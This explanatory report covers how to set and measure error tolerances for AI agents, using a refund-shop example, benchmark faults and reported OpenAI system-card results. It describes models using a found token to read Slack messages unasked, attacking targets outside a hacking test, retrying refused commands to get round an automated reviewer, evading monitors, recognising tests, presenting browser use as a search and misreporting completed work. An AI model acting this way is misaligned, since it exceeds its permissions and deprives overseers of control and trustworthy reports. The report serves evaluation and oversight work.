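| 2 | 1,260 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 2,100 | 10.5 million |

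The shop has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it plans for 600 payments, finds one error and then continues to 950, it gives the agent a second chance to pass. An agent with a true error rate of exactly 0.5% would then pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, and more often still if the shop kept extending the test after each new error.

Small samples also leave a check's miss rate uncertain. Anthropic measured the 17% miss rate of its automated check on only 52 actions that people had noticed, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. If the shop's agent gets 3% of payments wrong, a check with a 9% miss rate would let through about 3 wrong payments a day, and one with a 30% miss rate would let through about 9. The budget allows 5, so 52 cases are too few to show whether the check is good enough.

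To measure a 17% miss rate to within 5 percentage points, the shop would need to run the check on about 220 wrong payments. At 30 a day, collecting them would take about a week, provided somebody identified every one.

### Why nobody has measured a 99% time horizon

The same arithmetic explains why METR reports no time horizons near 99% reliability. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. The rule of three gives the same number, since 300 successes in a row show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

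If each band covered one doubling of length, eleven bands would cover tasks lasting from one minute to 34 hours and require 3,300 tasks. METR's original study had about 170. The tasks also have to differ from each other and resemble real work, or the set could leave out the kind of task the agent would fail.

METR's second condition is that far fewer than 1% of tasks have a wrong answer key or some other fault. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon would be zero for every model.

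### How wrong answer keys limit what a test can show

If correct work is marked wrong on a share e of tasks, no agent can score above 1 − e, however reliable it is. *τ-bench* is an extreme case. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found faults in 25 of its 50 airline tasks. In nine, the expected actions conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and the other eight had errors in the database or the grading.

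They found the faults by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that more capable agents failed more often. Language models then judged whether the agent's work deserved a pass, and the researchers checked each task by hand. Across 13 agents, the average share of tasks passed in all five runs rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when the researchers removed the faulty tasks. These averages imply that agents passed only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks in all five runs, so a perfect agent would have scored little more than 50% on the full set.

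Later versions of the benchmark have similar faults. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer in τ²-bench who cancelled two bookings and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708, but the grader's expected answer was $1,628, which included the cancelled bookings. *SENTINEL* (2026) replayed 2,572 failed runs on a newer set of banking tasks and found some tasks that no correct agent could pass. These tasks' expected results contradicted the bank's policy or the customer's situation, or depended on details that neither specified.

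Faulty answer keys also make agents look overconfident, because a correct answer given with high confidence is marked wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full airline set with the sound tasks, the agents were better calibrated on the sound ones.

The shop has no answer key, so staff decide which payments were wrong. If they mistakenly mark 1% of good payments as errors, the measured error rate can't fall below 1%, and no agent could meet the 0.5% limit. A second person can correct this by rechecking the few payments marked as wrong.

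Errors that the staff overlook are harder to deal with, because nobody rechecks a payment that looks fine. If reviewers recognise a share r of the errors and find none in n payments, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/(n × r). If they notice half of the errors, 600 apparently clean payments show only that the rate is below 1%. If they noticed 13.6%, as the paid testers of Claude Code did, the shop would need about 4,400 apparently clean payments to support a limit of 0.5%.

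### OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks

A model developer can test on a much larger scale than a shop. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI estimated how often the model would misbehave as a coding agent by replaying earlier work, a method called deployment simulation. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to its coding agent, Codex, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had Astra produce a new final turn. Another language model supplied the tools' replies and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the files.

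A monitor then read the model's reasoning and graded each turn for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, or 0.063% of tasks, with a 95% interval of about 0.043% to 0.088%. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%) on the same tasks. In one of Astra's flagged cases, a user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages without asking for permission.

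Neither model received a level 4 flag. By the rule of three, the upper bound on Astra's rate of level 4 flags is 3/54,218, or about 0.006%, which is roughly one in 18,000 tasks. If people gave Astra a million such tasks a day, it could still receive about 55 level 4 flags daily at that upper bound.

The bound is on how often the monitor flags misbehaviour, so it applies to misbehaviour itself only if the monitor detects every case. A medical paper, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm whenever they report finding none. If OpenAI's monitor detected half of the level 4 cases, the bound would double to 0.011%. If it detected one in ten, the bound would be 0.055%.

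Nobody knows the monitor's true detection rate for such cases, because every level 4 flag so far has been either a false positive or an artificial case that OpenAI made to test the monitor. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's does, and that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when told to. A model following a hidden plan might keep it out of its written reasoning, so the monitor could work worst in the cases level 4 is meant for.

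The bound also assumes that Astra behaves in the simulation as it would in use. OpenAI had another model compare each simulated turn with the original and pick the real one. It picked the simulated turn 42.6% of the time, and 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Leaving out those runs would raise the bound only slightly, to 0.0061%, but Astra may have recognised the test in other runs without writing it down.

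Earlier forecasts give some idea of how far off a simulation can be. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts for several GPT-5 models were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and an observed rate of 35.2, about 21 times as high. An error that large would raise Astra's 0.063% to 1.3%. But the forecasts were for ordinary chats, and the team traced most of its largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which it may be able to fix.

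Williams and colleagues interpret a clean result more cautiously than the rule of three would suggest. For an audit of about 700,000 real conversation turns, the rule would give a bound of 0.0004%. They instead assume that the audit reliably detects a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurs at least ten times, and they allow for up to ten unknown kinds. These assumptions raise the bound to 0.00286%, nearly seven times as high. The higher bound still assumes that the audit detects every kind of misbehaviour that occurs ten times or more.

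OpenAI considers the Astra results more useful for judging risk inside the company than for predicting how the model will behave for customers, who use it for different work. The results also cover only one turn per task, so they can't show how often a whole job fails.

### What breaks the arithmetic

The rule of three assumes independent trials that resemble future use. Repeated runs of the same task are not independent. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of 26 airline tasks five times. If an agent had succeeded in all 130 runs, treating them as independent would give an upper bound of 2.3% on its error rate. If the agent always did the same thing on the same task, the four repeats of each task would add no information, and the bound from 26 tasks would be about 11%. Repeats are still useful for measuring consistency, but for its 600 payments the shop should draw 600 different tickets at random.

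A changed model or tool can make earlier results out of date. If the shop's supplier replaces the model every 90 days, the agent makes only 90,000 payments between replacements. Even if every payment were correct, the bound on the error rate would be 0.003%, or one in 30,000, and the count would have to start again with the next model. Behaviour can also shift without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many kinds of misbehaviour varied more during one model's release than between that model and the next. OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions during this time may explain part of the variation.

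Models can often detect that they are being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations, and it labelled 99% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real and simulated conversations. When Apollo Research, a safety evaluator, tested Astra for deception, the model mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. According to OpenAI, Apollo therefore doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. For the same reason, the shop should test with real tickets instead of invented customers with obviously fake orders.

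The shop could also miss errors with a rare trigger, such as the courier's changed date format. If that format appears on one day in ten and the shop checks 600 payments on a single day, it has a 90% chance of missing the format. The chance of seeing it depends on the number of days tested, and the shop would need 29 days to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Astra's clean result in one hacking test did not carry over to another, which shows how much the situation can matter. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had to solve very hard hacking problems near planted targets that it was not supposed to attack, and it never attacked them. The UK AI Security Institute ran a different simulation, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident during a hacking test. Astra attacked targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet,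 and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. No real systems were involved, and Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated.

Customers can also trigger errors. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the rules. Two older models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, passed all five runs at similar rates, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant something it shouldn't, such as a refund. If customers learned that the shop's agent could be talked into refunds, its error rate would rise above the rate measured on last month's tickets.

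### Shadow running

Some of the missing evidence can come only from real tickets, and the shop can start collecting it before the agent sends any money. In a shadow run, staff handle every ticket as usual while the agent works on a copy, and the payment system records the agent's proposed payments without sending them. Over 29 days, the shop would collect 29,000 proposed payments and have a good chance of seeing the courier's changed format. The agent could make about 125 errors in those payments, a rate of 0.43%, and the upper bound on its error rate would still be below 0.5%.

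The shop can start by comparing the agent's decisions with the staff's, but if the staff get 1% of refunds wrong, a disagreement may be their mistake, so someone has to review the disagreements. The shop should also review a random sample of the cases where the agent and the staff agree, since both may have made the same mistake.

No customer loses money in a shadow run, although the agent still reads their data. Its access has to be read-only, or the test could cause the errors it is meant to count. Williams and colleagues avoid live systems because an unreleased model could leak data or make damaging changes during the evaluation. But in a shadow run the agent never faces the consequences of its actions. A customer who would have argued with the agent's reply sees only the employee's, so the run is weak evidence of how the agent handles pressure from customers.

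### Staged release

A staged release fills that gap by letting the agent act on a small share of tickets. OpenAI restricted internal use of Astra for an initial period before making it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot to full use.

Suppose the shop gives the agent a random 5% of tickets, or 50 payments a day, for 12 days. Staff check every payment on the day it goes out, and the shop stops the trial at the eighth error. If the agent's true error rate is 0.5%, the shop has only about a 1% chance of stopping the trial by mistake. With a 3% error rate, the agent would usually make its eighth error in five or six days, and the eight errors would cost $640. If the same agent handled all 1,000 tickets a day, its errors would cost about $2,400 on the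 first day.

The 5% of tickets has to be chosen at random for the result to apply to the rest. Starting with the easiest tickets would put less money at risk, but it would show only that the agent can handle easy tickets. Limiting the trial to 5% of tickets gives little protection against one very large loss, so the agent shouldn't have the batch tool during the trial.

### Continued monitoring

After full release, the agent produces more evidence in a day than it did in the whole 12-day trial, but every customer is exposed to its mistakes. Medical researchers also continue to study drugs after approval. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* planned to follow 1,250 patients who had received a painkiller already on the market. If none had developed liver trouble, the rule of three would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. The researchers expected a few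 cases even without the drug, so they also followed patients who had not received it. The shop could similarly have its staff handle some tickets, to tell whether a rise in errors comes from the agent or from a change that affects everyone, such as a confusing new returns policy.

Monitoring limits the damage only if the shop notices a change quickly. Suppose an update raises the agent's error rate from 0.5% to 3%, and staff audit 20 random payments a day, at a cost of $2 per audit. If they raise the alarm at three errors in a week, they have about a 79% chance of catching the change in the first week. By the end of that week, the shop has sent about 210 wrong payments worth $16,800. Auditing 100 payments a day and raising the alarm at four errors in two days would give them about an 85% chance of catching it within two days, after about $4,800 of wrong payments. The larger audit costs $200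 a day instead of $40. The shop might therefore use it only after a change to the model, the tools or the refund policy, and return to the smaller audit once the new version has its own track record.

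## How tolerances are set in practice

The shop calculated its limit of 0.5% wrong payments from its own costs. Few developers, evaluators or regulators publish a limit it could have used instead. Developers usually publish test results without a pass mark. Companies that use agents tend to limit what an agent may spend or access, not how often it may be wrong. Laws and guidelines mostly leave the acceptable error rate to whoever builds or runs the system.

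### OpenAI's test for destroyed work

OpenAI publishes a report on safety tests, called a system card, with each major model release. Several cards include a test of accidental destruction. An ordinary instruction like "clean the folder" can lead a coding agent to delete files permanently. OpenAI noticed that its agents were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the task.

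To train GPT-5.1-Codex-Max out of this habit, OpenAI simulated a user who made conflicting edits and rewarded the model for not reversing them. It then tested whether models preserved the user's changes and avoided destructive actions. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports a score of 0.75 for the new model, compared with 0.70 and 0.66 for two earlier models. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training and an added instruction for the model to ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing.

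OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) adds results from a harder test in which, after a long stretch of work, the agent has to undo its own changes without undoing the user's.

| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Undid its own changes perfectly | Preserved the user's work in the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | Not reported | Not reported |
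| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

OpenAI does not say explicitly whether a score is the share of runs that went well. If it is, the rate of destructive failures fell from 34% with GPT-5-Codex to 10% with GPT-5.5. OpenAI built the test around a situation it knew to be troublesome, so the 10% is not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary coding sessions.

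Whether a model passes would depend heavily on the test. GPT-5.3-Codex was much better than GPT-5.2-Codex at avoiding destructive actions, but in the harder test it preserved the user's work even less often. It would have passed a minimum of 0.85 for avoiding destructive actions but failed almost any minimum for preserving the user's work. OpenAI later trained its agents to undo only their own changes, and GPT-5.5 did so perfectly about half the time. The scores rose on the behaviour that OpenAI was training for, so they may be less informative about situations that nobody has trained for.

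None of these cards states a minimum score, but OpenAI's releases show roughly what it was willing to accept. It released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a score of 0.75, so any minimum for that test was no higher than that in November 2025. It also released GPT-5.4 Thinking with a slightly lower score than GPT-5.3-Codex, so a small decline was not enough to stop a release.

The same reasoning applies to confirmations. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.5 asked for confirmation before every financial transaction and before 98% of high-stakes messages. It scored 94% on general confirmations, and three earlier models scored between 91% and 94%. If OpenAI has a minimum for general confirmations, it was no higher than 91% when it released the lowest-scoring of the four models.

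### Four measurements of one improvement

OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulated workplaces described earlier. Every task could be completed safely. A failure was an unintended outcome, and OpenAI's examples include exposing confidential information, sharing a dashboard too broadly and deleting data.

OpenAI published results for four set-ups, two in the system card and two in the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. A confirmation policy tells the model when to ask the user before acting. Auto-review is a second model that can block some of the agent's commands.

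| Set-up | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, no added protections | 22.0% | 2.4% | 89% |
| System card, no confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 82% |
| System card, with confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 63% |
| Announcement, with Auto-review | 4.3% | 1.8% | 58% |

Astra did better in every comparison, but the reduction is largest, at 89%, where the models have no added protections. With either protection switched on, it is about 60%. OpenAI's page for business customers gives the 89% figure, although Codex users never get the version without confirmations, which OpenAI describes as an internal research configuration.

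A check's miss rate can also change when the agent does. In these results, Auto-review cut Sol's failures from 22.0% to 4.3%, leaving about a fifth of them. It cut Astra's from 2.4% to 1.8%, leaving three-quarters, probably because Astra makes fewer of the blatant mistakes that are easy to block. A company that replaced Sol with Astra and assumed Auto-review would still miss a fifth of the failures would expect a failure rate of about 0.5% but get 1.8%. The refund shop would therefore have to measure its check's miss rate again whenever it changed the model.

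The system card also breaks the failures down by kind. Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions with the confirmation policy was 4.3%, as noted in the section on checks. The table lists the remaining kinds.

| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaks | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
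| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Circumvented restrictions | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Astra's overall rate of 3.0% combines a 0% rate of destructive actions with a 4.5% rate of data leaks, which the confirmation policy did not reduce. A company that worries mainly about customer data would find the 4.5% figure more useful than the overall rate. OpenAI does not say how many tasks each kind of error covers, so the rule of three can't be used to calculate upper bounds for the rates reported as zero.

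More capable models were not always safer in this test. Without the policy, Sol's failure rate was 18.8%, compared with 13.5% for GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model from the same family. With the policy, Sol had the highest failure rate of the three GPT-5.6 models.

The shop can't compare its 0.5% limit directly with Astra's 4.3%, because OpenAI designed the tasks to cause mistakes. But if the agent made no errors on ordinary tickets and got 4.3% of payments wrong on tickets as hard as OpenAI's, the shop would stay within its limit as long as no more than about 12% of tickets were that hard (0.5/4.3).

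OpenAI also ran some of Anthropic's models without added protections. Claude Fable 5.1 failed 9.5% of the time, Claude Opus 5 11.5% and Claude Fable 5 18.3%, compared with 2.4% for Astra. This comparison is weaker evidence than an independent evaluator's would be, because OpenAI wrote the test and has an interest in the ranking. OpenAI also ran the test on Astra during training, so it could have kept whatever changes improved the score.

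### What OpenAI counts as breaking a restriction

OpenAI also tested what the models do after being blocked. In one test, Auto-review had just refused a command and told the agent not to try anything substantially similar. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, usually by retrying much the same command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited a gap in a deliberately misconfigured check. The launch announcement gives Sol a rate of 0.29% on a "circumvention benchmark", which seems to count only the exploits. Astra's rate is zero under both definitions.

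Another test used restrictions built into the working environment, such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products. Still, it released Astra despite this result, so it evidently doesn't require a low failure rate on every safety test.

Astra's apparent improvement also depends on which result one picks. In the hacking test with planted targets, the share of runs with attacks on those targets fell from 55.4% to zero. In the replay of OpenAI's own coding tasks, which is closer to everyday work, the rate of serious flags fell by about half.

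### A safety bar without a number

The Astra system card mentions a "safety bar" for the model's behaviour but gives no number for it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the card, mostly compares Astra with Sol and gives no error rate.

Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell just short of the bar for safety. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done during a task.

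This decision shows that OpenAI's bar can stop a release. It also suggests that the bar is at least partly a comparison with the previous model, though getting worse doesn't always block a release. OpenAI had earlier released GPT-5.5 despite estimating, from a replay of internal coding work in April 2026, that it was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 Thinking in several categories. For example, GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on what code it could change, or took action when the user had only asked a question.

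Severity may explain the difference. Nearly all of GPT-5.5's extra misbehaviour was minor, and both models had a rate of 0.01% at level 3 on OpenAI's scale from 0 to 4. OpenAI may tolerate a small increase in minor misbehaviour but not a decline in honesty about completed work. It has not stated a limit, so outsiders can't tell where the limit falls between these two cases.

They can't work it out by comparing cards either, because OpenAI replayed different tasks for the two models and may have changed the monitor in between. In the later replay of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra's rate at level 3 or above was 0.063%, about six times GPT-5.5's, but this doesn't show that Astra behaves worse.

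The rates also depend on what the monitor recognises. In tests for the *GPT-5.5 System Card*, the monitor read each case repeatedly and correctly flagged 97.6% of readings for 21 real level 3 cases, but only 69% for 63 borderline ones. OpenAI then removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to simulate misbehaviour that nobody had anticipated. The monitor still rated 95% of level 3 cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3.

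OpenAI's staff mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. This cut-off works as a tolerance, since the company accepts that people won't read most of the cases below it. A new kind of serious misbehaviour would more likely than not be rated below the cut-off. OpenAI is developing extra stages to bring unusual lower-rated cases to reviewers.

### Limits on capability

AI developers set explicit thresholds in their frontier safety frameworks, the policies that specify when a model needs stronger protections. These thresholds mostly concern what a model can do, such as help make a biological weapon, and they don't limit how often it makes mistakes in ordinary work.

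OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-protected target. Astra reached Critical because, with the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards, so crossing a capability threshold doesn't necessarily prevent a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts evaluations by whether they help assess High or Critical capability.

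In this framework, consistency is a reason to restrict a hacking agent, whereas a shop would want its refund agent to be as consistent as possible. Consistency is one of the three skills OpenAI looks for before rating a model High in cybersecurity, because an attacker whose tools work every time can do more damage and avoid discovery. GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of High partly because it wasn't consistent enough.

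OpenAI's approach to uncertainty about a model's capabilities would also suit error rates. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule this out, though it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. When it decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, it counts refusals as successes so that they don't make the model look less capable than it is. The shop could similarly assume that an agent exceeds the 0.5% limit until the evidence shows otherwise, and count doubtful payments as wrong.

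### What evaluators consider reliable enough

METR has remarked that some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more. This threshold is about usefulness, and a task can be worth automating even if some of its failures do harm. METR reports time horizons at success rates of 50% and 80%, so a published horizon doesn't show whether an agent reaches 98%.

The Princeton group suggests minimum scores that an agent should reach before leaving a pilot. These come closer to a tolerance, but each organisation has to choose them for its own work. An average safety score would be too coarse for the shop, because its current agent would score 0.97 even though it makes six times as many wrong payments as the budget allows.

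### How companies limit the agents they use

A company that deploys an agent can set a tolerance without specifying an error rate, by deciding what the agent may do on its own. For example, the contact-centre agent described at the beginning issues refunds by itself only up to a limit the company has approved.

OpenAI's customers can make similar decisions. Developers who build on its models can write their own policy on when the agent must ask for confirmation, alongside OpenAI's rules for high-risk actions. By default, Codex has no network access and can edit files only in the current project, but users can loosen both restrictions. At launch, Astra was off in ChatGPT Enterprise until an administrator enabled it.

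A limit on each refund doesn't cap the shop's total loss, which would still be $400 a day at an error rate of 0.5% and $2,400 at 3%. Companies may prefer such limits because they work from the first day, while an error target is useful only if somebody checks enough actions to know the error rate.

The customers OpenAI quotes in the Astra announcement don't mention a tolerable error rate. Jane Street, a trading firm, praises code that needs less rework, and Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, praises the model for noticing unsupported assumptions. OpenAI chose these testimonials to sell the model, so they are weak evidence of what the firms require in private.

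OpenAI is a large user of its own agents. Each Astra-class model had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. Monitors alert people who can stop an agent's work, and OpenAI paused any work that didn't yet comply with the new safeguards. It describes these procedures in some detail but gives no pass mark for the evaluation.

OpenAI now also monitors customers' use of Astra and automatically stops activity that might be unauthorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may have to review the action before the agent continues. In software that uses the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops. OpenAI acknowledges that this sometimes interrupts legitimate work. If the shop built its agent on the API, it would need a plan for tickets that stop halfway, for instance after the agent has marked an order as refunded but before it has sent the money.

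Numerical targets are more common in older fields. Google's reliability engineers use error budgets that can halt new releases, and Waymo publishes its crash rates. Both count events that are fairly easy to recognise, such as a failed query or a collision. A wrong refund is harder to count because someone has to compare the payment with the order and the returns policy.

### Guidance and law

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, recommends deciding how closely to monitor an agent based on the stakes of its actions, whether people can reverse them, and the agent's affordances, meaning what its tools and permissions allow it to do. These factors correspond closely to severity, reversibility and the permissions that determine blast radius. The guidance ranks situations by how much oversight they need but sets no error rate for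 any of them.

Singapore's government published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's permissions before deployment and to choose which actions need a person's approval, such as high-stakes or irreversible ones. It too leaves the tolerable error rate to the organisation. For the refund agent, both documents would support requiring approval for batches and for emails with customer data, but neither specifies whether an $80 payment needs it.

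The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it doesn't specify a number either. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers have to declare the system's accuracy level and the metric used to measure it in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires them to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are defined in advance and suited to the system's purpose. Providers therefore have to choose a number themselves before testing.

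The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A refund agent would not normally count as high-risk, so the shop could use the Act's procedure as a model but probably wouldn't have to follow it.

A declared accuracy level also doesn't necessarily show how often an agent does harm. A more useful declaration would state how often each kind of action does harm and which checks were on during the test.

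### Published limits or judgement by context

A limit fixed in advance is hard to relax once the results are in. If OpenAI had published its limit before testing GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Astra, anyone could have checked whether it applied the same one to both. As things stand, people outside the company have to trust its judgement.

A fixed limit also prevents small declines from adding up. Developers often compare a new model with the last one, and a test may be too small to detect a slight decline. OpenAI, for example, notes that most of GPT-5.5's declines on its tests of disallowed content were not statistically significant. Suppose each new model's failure rate is 5% higher than the last one's, a difference too small for the test to detect. After ten releases, a rate of 3.0% would have risen by 63%, to 4.9%. A fixed limit of 4% would have stopped the decline before then.

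The main objection is that a failure rate means little apart from the test that produced it. Astra's was 0.063% for serious flags on replayed coding tasks, 3.0% on adversarial office tasks and 19% on ignored warnings. Under a general limit of 1%, Astra would pass or fail depending on which test the developer chose. Developers also replace tests that have become too easy, and they can't simply apply the old limit to a harder test.

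The stakes of an error also depend on how the model is used. OpenAI doesn't know whether a customer will use Astra to refund a $20 T-shirt or to change hospital appointments. A limit strict enough for the hospital might keep a useful model from the shop, while meeting a limit lenient enough for the shop wouldn't show that the model is reliable enough for the hospital.

These are good reasons not to set one limit for a whole model, but a developer could still set one for a single kind of action on a named test. For example, it could announce that it won't release a model that makes unauthorised transactions in more than 5% of a given set of tasks with the default protections on. Astra would have passed with 4.3%, and Sol would have failed with 7.4%. The developer could keep the tasks secret, so that nobody could train a model on them, and still publish the limit and the result. When it moved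 to a harder test, it could run an old model on both tests and explain how it had chosen the new limit.

Such a limit would need a minimum for usefulness beside it, or an agent could pass by hardly ever using its tools.

Whatever developers publish, it is mainly up to the deployer to decide what error rate is acceptable for a particular action, because the deployer knows the consequences of a mistake and can see what the agent does on real work. The shop can write down its limit of 0.5% for payments, the period over which it counts errors, the actions that always need approval, and who can suspend the agent. It has reason to publish the error rate and the limit, because its customers bear part of the risk. It should probably not disclose the exact amount that triggers a review. If dishonest customers knew that nobody checks refunds up to $80, they would keep their claims within that amount.
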